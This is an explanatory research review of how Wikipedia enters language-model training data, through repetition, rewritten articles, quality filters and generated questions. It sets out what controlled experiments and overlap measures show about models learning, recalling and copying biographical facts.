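Some developers deliberately repeat Wikipedia's facts in the training text. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a language model revise English Wikipedia articles for clarity and formatting, and added the revised versions to the training text. The revision changes the wording but should keep the facts the same, including any errors. If the model introduces a new mistake, the training text contains two conflicting versions of that fact.

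NVIDIA also released these revised articles as part of a larger collection of model-written text, and other developers now train on them. Droste and colleagues trained Soofi S on that collection for about 5.4 passes. If the collection covers an article, Soofi S was trained on that article, original or revised, nearly 12 times, about twice as often as Wikipedia's weight alone implies. *Motif 3* (2026) drew about 70% of its 12.5 trillion tokens from NVIDIA's public data, including the same collection.

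Developers also reuse generated questions that others have published. Soofi S's late training phase includes 25.8 billion tokens of questions and answers from the pool that Olmo 3's developers published. Two sets in that pool, one based on Reddit and one on Wikipedia, add up to exactly that size, so Soofi S very probably trained on the Wikipedia questions too.

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA went further and extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles, much as FActScore splits a biography into claims, then had a model turn each statement into a question. To test these questions, NVIDIA added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a training run based on Nemotron 3 Nano. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from 40.24% to 50.16%.

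This is good evidence that material derived from Wikipedia can raise a factual score even when it is added late in training. Some of the added questions were multiple-choice, like the test, so the model may also have improved by practicing the format, and the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the facts.

### Routes that favor its style or its sources

Quality filters also give Wikipedia influence beyond its own tokens. A developer trains a small program on examples of good pages, then uses its scores to decide which web pages to keep or repeat. GPT-3's developers included Wikipedia among the good examples. Such a filter gives higher scores to pages that resemble an encyclopedia, regardless of the facts they contain.

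LLaMA's developers instead trained a filter to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia cites, and discarded pages that did not fit. This filter comes closer to selecting text that repeats Wikipedia's facts, because a cited page often contains the fact for which Wikipedia cites it. But the page's wording differs from Wikipedia's, and the page may be right where Wikipedia is wrong. The research mixture above appears to include cited pages directly, because a source labelled "Wikiref" supplies 7.4% of its text, more than Wikipedia does.

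Not every developer still uses filters of this kind. Olmo 3's developers took their good examples from instruction data, chatbot conversations and a collection of simple explanations, and did not list Wikipedia articles as a source.

Another technique has a language model rewrite ordinary web pages in Wikipedia's style. The best-known version is WRAP, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. *RePro* (2025), which uses WRAP as a baseline, describes prompting Mistral-7B-Instruct to rephrase each page as Wikipedia-style text.

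*Nemotron-CC* (2024) reproduces that prompt and adds others. One has the model write sentences like those in textbooks and Wikipedia, but includes the instruction "Only restate what is already in the text." If the model follows that instruction, a rewritten page repeats Wikipedia's facts only when the original page copied or drew on a Wikipedia article.

In Nemotron 3 Nano's main training phase, model-written versions of web pages had a combined weight of about 32%, compared with 0.6% for Wikipedia. Only part of that 32% imitates Wikipedia, since some of the rewriting prompts ask for lists or for questions and answers instead. Still, a model could pick up an encyclopedic tone mostly from pages unrelated to Wikipedia. FActScore does not count a claim as supported because of its tone, so these pages explain little of why a model scores well.

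Olmo 3's developers tested five kinds of rewritten text from Nemotron-CC and kept only the question-and-answer text. The other four did worse than unaltered web pages.

### Whether Wikipedia is "heavily weighted"

Wikipedia does not make up a large share of the training text for the recent large models in the table. People often describe it as heavily weighted in training data, which is accurate for some models in the sense that their developers repeat Wikipedia more than other sources.

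GPT-3's developers used Wikipedia 3.4 times in training but their filtered web pages only 0.44 times on average, so a Wikipedia article occurred nearly eight times as often as a filtered web page. Soofi S's developers planned five main-phase passes over English Wikipedia, three over the best web pages and none over pages of medium quality. But English Wikipedia was not the source they planned to repeat most, because they also planned five passes over a set of mathematical exercises and more than eight over a set of German web pages.

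Olmo 3's developers gave Wikipedia little extra weight in the main phase of training. They used 68% of their Wikipedia collection, compared with 64% of all their data, but repeated mathematical web pages about four and a half times.

The most important number for a biography is how often each fact occurs in the training text, compared with any conflicting version. A celebrity's year of birth appears on so many websites that a dozen occurrences from Wikipedia make little difference, but for an obscure person, those dozen may be most of the occurrences in the training text.

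Suppose Marta Ellingsen's Wikipedia article gives the wrong year, 1931, once, and the right year, 1932, appears only on a local history website. With the mixture used for Soofi S, the model would process the wrong year about 12 times, counting the revised version of the article. If the history page were in the top quality tier, the model would process the right year about three times in the page's original wording, and more often if the data included rewritten versions. If the page were in the medium tier, the model would never process it.

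The people most affected are those whom few sources mention. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied web pages that a widely used quality filter would remove. They looked for pages that disagree about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, and kept the cases where independent sources supported both versions. They put the resulting 1,094 questions to 32 models that had no access to documents. Even the best model gave both versions for only 52.4% of the questions, and it gave just one version for nearly all the rest.

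Pan and colleagues also counted the documents behind each version. More documents supported the dominant version, and models were more likely to give both versions when more documents supported the less common one. This is a correlation, and the disagreements came from the web in general rather than from Wikipedia. But it suggests that filtering out independent pages can strengthen Wikipedia's version of a fact even if no Wikipedia text is added.

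## Controlled training experiments

Published training mixtures show how often a model processed Wikipedia but not what it learned there, because the same facts also appear in other training text. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the training text themselves. They invent people whom no other text mentions, or train two models on text that differs only by a known set of documents. Apart from chance, any difference in what the two models can answer then comes from those documents.

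### One biography per person or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked whether a model that answers a question about a person has extracted the answer from a biography or was trained on a similar question. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. The city of work depended on the employer, and the other details were drawn independently at random. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

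They trained a small model with 124 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) from scratch on all the biographies. In a second stage, they trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on these people's biographies hundreds of times, but never on a question about them.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each detail in it with over 99% accuracy. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. More than half of its correct answers were dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. Larger models and more passes did not solve the problem. Accuracy on the questions rose only when the training text presented the same facts in different ways.

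| Biographies of each person in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, different wording, same order | 41% |
| Five, different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The training settings were the same in every row, so the gain came from variety and not from extra training.

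To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifiers' accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers identified nearly every detail as soon as the model processed the person's name.

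The experiment separates encoding from recall. A model has encoded a fact if it can complete the fact in its original context, and it can recall the fact if it can also produce it when asked in another way. (This differs from recall as a metric, which measures how many of the important facts an answer covers.) The model trained on one fixed biography per person had encoded nearly everything but could recall very little.

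A request for a biography can hide that gap, because such a model could probably recite the whole biography from the name alone. The name leads to the date of birth, the date leads to the birth city, and so on. The model would then score close to 100% on FActScore, even though it could not name the person's employer when asked directly.

Questions in the training text also help, if they come early enough. In another run, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the first stage of training. The model then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography. The developers of Olmo 3 and Soofi S similarly added questions based on Wikipedia late in pretraining, which may help a model recall facts from other articles too.

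### People with only one article

Celebrities have many differently worded biographies, but most people whom training data rarely mentions do not. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000 kept one biography each, and the training text contained no questions about them.

Even so, the model's accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a more natural version of the test, which used biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Apparently the model learned from the varied biographies to attach facts to names, and then did so for everyone. The extra text had to resemble the biographies, however. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved but it still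 did poorly on the questions.

The result is fairly encouraging for a real person with a single Wikipedia article. Real training text describes celebrities in many ways, often in the same style as the articles on obscure people, so a large model can probably recall some of what it encoded from one article. A model trained only on text like that article might learn to recite it and little else.

Soofi S may not have encoded much from Wikipedia, though. The invented biographies were six sentences long, and the model in the basic experiment processed each one 540 times. Soofi S processed each English Wikipedia article only about a dozen times, even counting revised versions.

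### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect of repetition under more realistic conditions. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the web text alone and another on the same text with insertions. The insertions included biographies of invented people and 1,000-character passages from Wikipedia articles on recent events. They inserted each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256, and removed web pages that matched an inserted text. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training text.

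The random choice makes the results causal. In ordinary training data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, and a model may reproduce it for either reason. Here, apart from the insertions themselves, the texts inserted 16 times differ only by chance from those never inserted.

After sixteen insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing biographical detail with close to 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the biography up to that detail. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. The difference was clearest for a random identification code at the end of each biography, which the models could reproduce after the full text but not after the name alone. As in the smaller experiments, the models had encoded the information but could not recall it from the name.

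The Wikipedia passages show that a model can learn something from a text well before it can recite it. After four insertions, the same model predicted a passage measurably better than passages it had never processed. The model did not continue passages word for word noticeably more often until they had been inserted 16 times.

The same number of insertions had less effect in the larger corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 insertions in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 3,200 in the 20 trillion tokens of Soofi S's main phase, which included only about four passes over Wikipedia. The 3,200 figure is far outside the tested range and should not be taken literally. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, so a large production model may need far fewer than 3,200. But the comparison suggests that facts about celebrities,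 which thousands of pages repeat, are much easier to encode than facts from one article.

Wei and colleagues also tested the effect of timing by training six more models with 1 billion parameters, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. The model that received all of them in the first quarter had forgotten the texts by the end of training, while the one that received them all in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that received them throughout. Two training recipes with the same number of passes can therefore have different effects, and the Wikipedia-heavy late phase of OLMo 2 7B probably contributed more to its memorization of Wikipedia than the one earlier pass.

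Another pair of models was trained on rewordings of the biographies instead of exact copies. When the number of insertions was high, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings was better at supplying details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings, in a model dozens of times larger and trained mostly on ordinary web text. It also suggests that NVIDIA's revised Wikipedia articles improve recall more than additional copies of the originals would.

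The models without insertions had been trained on no text about the invented people, but they could often guess a person's nationality from the name. A model trained on no text about Marta Ellingsen could likewise call her Norwegian, and FActScore would count the claim as supported. With real people, an evaluator usually has no comparison model trained without text about them, and so cannot tell how many supported claims are guesses.

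### Learning facts and learning wording

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) found that verbatim memorization and recall do not always occur together, which suggests that they are not simply stages of the same process, even if repetition can produce both. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events, list the people, places and other details of each event in a structured outline, and then write documents about it in the style of news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers tested models only on those that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

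The researchers then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% invented material and 95% ordinary web text. Early in this training, the models became better at predicting related but differently worded documents that had been held back. With further repetition, the models memorized the training documents word for word, and their predictions of the held-back documents got worse.

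Training on the outlines improved multiple-choice answers the least, even though the outlines contain little besides facts and the models memorized them quickly. Training on the varied documents worked much better, even when the researchers left out all the news articles or all the blog posts. The comparison is not entirely fair, because there were far fewer outlines than documents, so the models saw each outline more often. The result still fits the experiments with invented biographies, where hundreds of passes over one wording did not produce recall.

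A further test makes the gains harder to interpret. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on documents about two-thirds of the events and asked it questions about the rest. Its accuracy on those questions rose almost as much as on questions about the events in its training text. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the invented documents caused it, but not simply by supplying the facts. The model may have learned what GPT-4o's stories tend to contain, and the researchers suspect that the events overlap more than intended.

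Wikipedia biographies follow conventions, so a model trained on many of them learns typical details of a botanist's or ambassador's life. Its score can therefore rise even for people whose articles it wasn't trained on. To measure what it learned about particular people, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar people who don't appear in the training text.

### How knowledge of people develops

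*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed this process step by step in a model with 44 million parameters. The study used the same kind of invented biographies but held out some of each person's sentence templates for testing. The model could therefore do well only by producing a person's details after wording absent from that person's training biographies.

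The model learned in three phases. It first learned general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals. It began to connect particular people with their details only after this plateau. Each doubling of the number of people lengthened the plateau by about 75%.

While its performance was flat during the plateau, the model was developing the internal connections that let it look up a detail by name. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by copying these connections from a model that had already passed the plateau and restarting training with them, which made the plateau disappear.

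The plateau was also shorter when some people occurred much more often than others. This partly explains why including celebrities improved results for people with one biography. Frequent examples let the model develop its lookup mechanism sooner, and the mechanism then works for everyone. The drawback is that each extra biography of a celebrity replaces one about somebody else. After the plateau, the model learned fastest when everyone occurred equally often. Training on a few people first and on everyone afterwards gave the best results.

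Once the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to confidently give specific, wrong details about people who did not appear in its training text, instead of falling back on general statistics. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had trained on, so it had some internal signal that could support abstention. Production models that write detailed but unsupported biographies of obscure people may be doing something similar, although they differ from this model in almost every other way.

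When the model was trained on new people after the main training, it lost much of what it had learned about the earlier ones within a few hundred steps, and by then it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the forgetting but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on people already in its training data did not cause this forgetting. OLMo 2's late phase is closer to this last case because it reuses the Wikipedia text of the main phase, though it also adds other material.

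### Removing documents

Experiments with invented people allow tight control, but their results may not hold for real facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) took real trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten such documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

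People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why models do worse on them. To test directly whether accuracy depends on relevant training documents, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the relevant documents from C4 and trained a second model on what remained.

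The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions with few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly either. The experiment therefore provides the weakest evidence about obscure people, for whom a single Wikipedia article would matter most.

The deletion was also crude. Of 300 sampled documents that the search had identified as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information. The researchers removed about 30% of C4 and trained the second model for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. They looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted. Results on questions whose documents remained would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training.

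They also counted the relevant documents for each trivia question in Wikipedia and in four other collections. Wikipedia's rank correlations with the others ranged from 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 would mean that the questions came in the same order. The facts that Wikipedia mentions often are mostly those that the rest of the web mentions often, which makes Wikipedia's own contribution hard to isolate.

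In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, leaving out one group of sources each time. Wikipedia was among the sources they left out. They then gave every model the same additional training in answering questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions, grouped by the kind of text the questions drew on. The table shows the change in score compared with a model trained on the whole Pile.

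| Source removed | Share of the Pile left | Questions based on Wikipedia | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 98% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 93% | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 93% | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Legal texts | 91% | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 73% | −3.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia from the training data hurt performance on Wikipedia-based questions less than removing books or general web pages did. Longpre and colleagues suggest that large, varied sources cover enough subjects to largely make up for the loss of a specialized one. The model trained without the Wikipedia source also probably still saw the text of many Wikipedia articles through copies in Common Crawl.

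The small drop is weak evidence that Wikipedia hardly matters. Removing legal texts lowered scores on the Wikipedia questions twice as much as removing Wikipedia did, which is hard to explain except by chance or some indirect effect. With only one model for each removal, we can't tell how much the scores would vary between identical runs. None of the question sets requires writing a biography, and many are reading tests that supply a passage containing the answer, so they only partly measure stored facts.

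In one experiment, *Cite Pretrain* (2025) took a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, which had already been trained on plenty of Wikipedia text, and continued its training on 418 million tokens of Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 34.7% to 31.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 26.0% to 25.3% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles.

The explanation offered is that Llama had already memorized much of Wikipedia and so had little left to gain. The model often named the right Wikipedia article even when it got the answer wrong, which supports this explanation. But the results on invented biographies suggest another, that the added text was in a form that does little for recall. The model may also have been too small to store more facts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

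### Matched models with and without Wikipedia

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical models with and without Wikipedia and scored their biographies against an independent reference. Longpre and colleagues came closest in how they trained their models, but they tested question answering instead of biographies. *It's All Training* scored claims about subjects whose articles it had used and subjects whose articles it had not, but it checked them against Wikipedia itself. OpenAI removed Wikipedia from the training text of its 2019 model, GPT-2, but there is no matching GPT-2 trained with Wikipedia for comparison.

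The controlled experiments cannot fill this gap by themselves. Apart from the 8-billion-parameter models, the models trained from scratch on invented people were far smaller than those in use today. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results in a follow-up with 20 million people and a 1-billion-parameter model, so their main finding does not depend on a tiny model. A more serious limit is that the invented people's details are mostly unrelated to each other and come in short, uniform sentences, while a real article mixes dates with stories and opinions, and other pages repeat parts of it.

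The wording also varied little. Allen-Zhu and Li used one fixed question for each detail and at most five biographies per person. Their 96.6% is therefore the accuracy on six questions that the model had been trained to answer about other people. It does not show how accurately a model would answer an unfamiliar question, or one that gives the detail and asks for the person. Researchers have tested that reversed form on deployed models instead.

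A direct test would start with two copies of the same corpus and remove from one of them Wikipedia's articles, their web copies and the text that models had derived from them. Other text would take their place, so that both models trained for equally long. An evaluator would then check both models' biographies against Wikipedia and against a reference that did not draw on it, and calculate:

Wikipedia-specific gain = (gain from Wikipedia in the score against Wikipedia) − (gain from Wikipedia in the score against the independent reference)

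Suppose training on Wikipedia raised a model's score against Wikipedia by 20 points and its score against an independent reference by 18. Most of what the model had learned would then also be correct according to the independent reference. If the second score rose by only 5 points, much of the improvement would be specific to Wikipedia, although an evaluator would first have to rule out that the independent reference covered fewer of the facts. The evaluator would also need several runs of each model to separate the effect from chance.

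The training would require a moderate amount of computing by current standards. Wei and colleagues trained one model with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in about 7,600 processor-hours, equivalent to about five days on 64 high-end graphics processors. Finding and removing every reworded copy of Wikipedia would probably be harder than the training.

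## How much of Wikipedia's wording models reproduce

Anyone with a copy of Wikipedia can compare a model's output with it word for word, without training a new model or knowing what text the developers used. These comparisons usually find many short matches in factual prose and few long ones, though the counts depend heavily on how matches are measured. It is harder to tell how many of the matches come from Wikipedia rather than from other text with the same wording.

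### Ways to measure copied wording

Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or characters. An evaluator calculates the share of n-grams in a model's output that also occur in the reference. Short n-grams often turn up in a large collection of text by coincidence, so *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) starts at five words. Long n-grams rarely match by coincidence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) compared model-written research papers with unrelated human ones and found no shared run of 13 words.

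Another measure is the length of the longest unbroken sequence of words that two texts share. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) uses it to detect copying from an author's work. This measure can reveal one copied sentence in an otherwise original text, but not how much was copied in total.

In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it continues the passage word for word. This tests verbatim memorization, meaning what the model can reproduce when prompted with the original wording. Overlap measures instead capture how much of that wording appears in its answers to ordinary questions.

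Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, introduced a measure designed for comparisons with the whole of Wikipedia. Their QUIP-Score (short for Quoted Information Precision) uses runs of 25 characters, or about five words:

QUIP-Score(output) = 25-character runs in the output that occur in the corpus ÷ all 25-character runs in the output

The runs overlap, so a 60-character text contains 36 of them. Suppose the article on Marta Ellingsen begins "Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who studied mosses." and nothing else in Wikipedia matches the outputs below.

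| Output | Runs found | QUIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who studied mosses. | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who studied ferns. | 29 of 35 | 83% |
| Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist known for her work on mosses. | 17 of 46 | 37% |
| Ellingsen, a botanist from Norway, was an expert on mosses. | 0 of 35 | 0% |

The second sentence is wrong and scores 83%. The last one repeats the article's facts and scores zero.

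To check the measure, Weller and colleagues applied it to 1,000 Wikipedia pages, which scored 99.9% on average, and to 1,000 documents from the Pile, which scored 17.0%, so a score in the high teens needs no special explanation. They also read 50 model-written answers from each quarter of the scale and judged about 20% to be hallucinations in the two lowest quarters, 12% in the next and 6% in the highest. The difference between the lowest and highest quarters is only that between about ten answers and three, but it is in the expected direction.

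### Telling a model to use Wikipedia

Weller and colleagues tested whether a simple instruction could make models quote more from Wikipedia. They asked ChatGPT questions from several existing datasets and had it give a short answer followed by an explanation. They scored the answer for accuracy and calculated the QUIP-Score of the explanation. The table shows the results for HotpotQA and for Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google.

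| Instruction added to the question | Natural Questions: overlap | Natural Questions: accuracy | HotpotQA: overlap | HotpotQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 35.7 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 36.6 |
| A statement that a direct quote from Wikipedia follows | 33.8 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
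| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 22.4 | 35.0 |

(Accuracy on HotpotQA includes partial credit.)

The instructions generally changed the wording more than the accuracy. The most effective one raised overlap with Wikipedia on Natural Questions by 4.2 points and accuracy by one point. When the instruction named Reddit instead, overlap fell by 6.3 points, about a fifth, but accuracy fell by only 1.3. ChatGPT evidently could give most of its correct answers without Wikipedia's phrasing. An exception was a prompt that announced a direct quote, which raised overlap by one point but lowered accuracy by more than five.

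The same instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia also increased overlap in the other models. The next table gives the changes relative to each model's starting point. ELI5 is a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| Model | Overlap, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Overlap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Overlap, ELI5 |
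|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +12.8% | +3.0% | +7.4% | +1.4% | +16.2% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | +14.7% | +20.6% | +14.4% | +7.2% | +16.5% |
| GPT-4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | +17.6% |
| GPT-J Instruct | +15.2% | Same answers | +13.9% | Same answers | +18.1% |
| Koala 7B | +6.3% | Same answers | +5.0% | Same answers | +35.5% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | +41.5% | Same answers | +20.7% | Same answers | +105.2% |

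The last three models could not reliably give an answer and an explanation at once, so the researchers asked for the answer first and added the instruction only when they asked for the explanation. The instruction therefore could not affect these models' accuracy. Of the two models whose accuracy it could affect, only OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 improved by much.

GPT-J's training data included the same copy of Wikipedia that the researchers used for the QUIP-Score. GPT-J responded to the instruction about as strongly as OpenAI's models did, so a mismatch between that copy and the one OpenAI used is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

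Overlap also rose with the number of training passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and the answer. Biographies of well-known people should therefore contain more of Wikipedia's wording than biographies of obscure people. For them, a lack of copied text may only mean that the model never memorized the article.

### Overlap in ordinary answers

Most users don't mention Wikipedia in their prompts. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, calculated QUIP-Scores for plain answers to Natural Questions. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9%, Llama 3.1 8B 33.0% and Gemma 2 9B 30.0%, all close to the 32.8% for ChatGPT. These scores are about twice that of the Pile documents, but the comparison exaggerates the copying because the answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia pages. Even an answer in original wording will share names and set phrases with those pages.

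Zhang and colleagues also raised Llama 2's overlap score from 34.9% to 50.4% by generating 32 answers to each question and keeping the one with the most overlap. They then trained the model to prefer those of its own answers that quoted more, which brought the score to 54.5%. Because the model had written the training examples itself, the training probably changed how it answered rather than adding to its knowledge of Wikipedia. An overlap score describes a model under one way of prompting and choosing answers, so it does not measure how much of Wikipedia the model has memorized.

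The broadest study of everyday requests is *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024). They collected 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks, ran them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and searched for the models' text in 10 terabytes of web text from before March 2022. Their overlap rate is the share of characters in exact matches of at least 50 characters, twice the length the QUIP-Score requires. The average rate ranged from 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

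Encyclopedia articles had one of the highest match rates, above 27% on average. This is the study's closest figure to a biography test, but it is based on only 20 prompts, and the matches could come from anywhere on the web. Claude 3 Opus exactly reproduced a 1,170-character passage from a Wikipedia article about black holes. Only about 0.01% of all outputs contained a match of 1,000 characters, and about 2.5% contained one of 100.

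Some of this overlap is certainly memorization. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap rate was almost twice as high for events from before the end of their training data as for later ones. People also copied less than models did on comparable tasks. The median overlap rate for human-written stories, film reviews and explanations was zero, although a few reviewers had plagiarized whole reviews. But Aerni and colleagues had no human-written encyclopedia articles for comparison, and those might well share many more phrases with the web than film reviews do.

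Telling the Llama 3.1 models to avoid existing text cut their reproduction rate from about 16% to about 6%. Even then, some outputs contained exact matches of 600 to 700 characters.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and the more recent checks mostly concern other kinds of writing. *StoryScope* (2026) compared model-written stories with the human stories they were modelled on, and flagged 0.70% of 50,672 comparisons as high risk for memorization. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* gave models the title and abstract of a published paper and had them write the rest. Excluding the abstract, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the originals. We can't infer much about biographies from either result, because how much models copy depends on the kind of writing. Aerni and colleagues found three to ten times as much overlap in explanatory writing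 as in creative writing.

### ChatGPT's summaries of Wikipedia biographies

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2024) provide some direct evidence on biographies in *Reducing Hallucinations in Entity Abstract Summarization with Facts-Template Decomposition*, though their study was designed to measure something else. They trained small models to summarize web pages about artists and footballers, then scored each summary by its similarity to the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. They excluded ChatGPT from the comparison because it could write summaries similar to Wikipedia's without the web pages, which they called obvious data leakage.

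That was a sensible decision, since the test was meant to measure how well a model uses the documents it receives. But it is weak evidence of copied wording, because Zhu and colleagues print only two examples and neither is close to a copy. ChatGPT described Peter Wichers as a Swedish musician and producer best known for his work in the melodic death metal band Soilwork. Wikipedia's sentence describes him as one of the band's founding members. The longest string the two sentences share is "melodic death metal band", which is 25 characters long if you count the space before it. If ChatGPT's sentence were scored against that Wikipedia summary alone, one of its 97 25-character runs would match, for a QUIP-Score of about 1%.

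The other example, on the footballer Marc Muniesa, would score about 11%. The matching words, "is a Spanish professional football", would fit thousands of other people. But ChatGPT gave his correct date of birth, which all the small models in the published comparison got wrong even though they had the web pages. It also named his birthplace, which is not in the summary. ChatGPT had clearly stored facts about Muniesa, possibly from Wikipedia, but two sentences with so little shared wording cannot show that it had memorized the summaries.

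### LLMpedia and Grokipedia

The newest comparison with Wikipedia's text uses whole articles. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. They compared 1,000 of its articles with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. All the subjects were among the most edited on English Wikipedia. xAI does not disclose how it produces Grokipedia's text.

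Their main measure of similarity was TF-IDF cosine. It turns each article into a list of word counts, gives extra weight to words that few articles use, and compares two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. It ignores word order, so a high score indicates shared vocabulary, not necessarily copied sentences. They measured accuracy by having a language model extract up to ten claims from each article and check them against Wikipedia. Unlike FActScore, this check distinguished contradicted claims from unverifiable ones.

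| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF similarity to Wikipedia | 0.256 | 0.493 |
| Overlap in two-word runs | 0.090 | 0.200 |
| Overlap in three-word runs | 0.026 | 0.079 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Claims that Wikipedia contradicts | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable claims | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

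LLMpedia's articles were about half as similar to Wikipedia's and had a third of the overlap in three-word sequences, but Wikipedia supported more of their claims. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that closeness to Wikipedia's wording is not a proxy for truth. The comparison does show that an article can agree with Wikipedia on most points while sharing little of its phrasing, at least on heavily edited subjects.

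The comparison cannot show that staying close to Wikipedia's wording makes an article less accurate. The two encyclopedias come from different models and different procedures, one of them secret, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Article length could also explain it. Ten claims cover much more of a 2,000-word article than of a 7,400-word one, and a longer article has more room for details that Wikipedia leaves out. The figures fit that explanation, since unverifiable claims account for 5.8 of the 6.9 points between the two systems and contradicted claims for only one. Longer articles may also share more vocabulary with Wikipedia because they use more words.

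The result is compatible with Weller and colleagues' finding that answers with more quotation had fewer hallucinations, because the two studies made different comparisons. Weller and colleagues compared answers to the same set of questions, where a long match with Wikipedia may indicate that the model learned the subject well. Saeed and Razniewski compared two systems that write in different ways. A better test of whether copying affects accuracy would have one model write articles of the same length with and without access to Wikipedia.

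### Reliance on Wikipedia without its wording

A model may have learned its facts from Wikipedia even if the overlap is low. Any paraphrase can bring the overlap close to zero, as the last sentence about Marta Ellingsen does. Even changing capital letters or spacing breaks a match, which is why Weller and colleagues describe the QUIP-Score as a lower bound on quotation.

Training on reworded text can produce the same effect. A model trained on NVIDIA's revised Wikipedia articles could repeat Wikipedia's mistakes in different words. Training on varied wording also improved recall in the experiments with invented people, so the models that recall the most facts from Wikipedia may copy the least of its wording.

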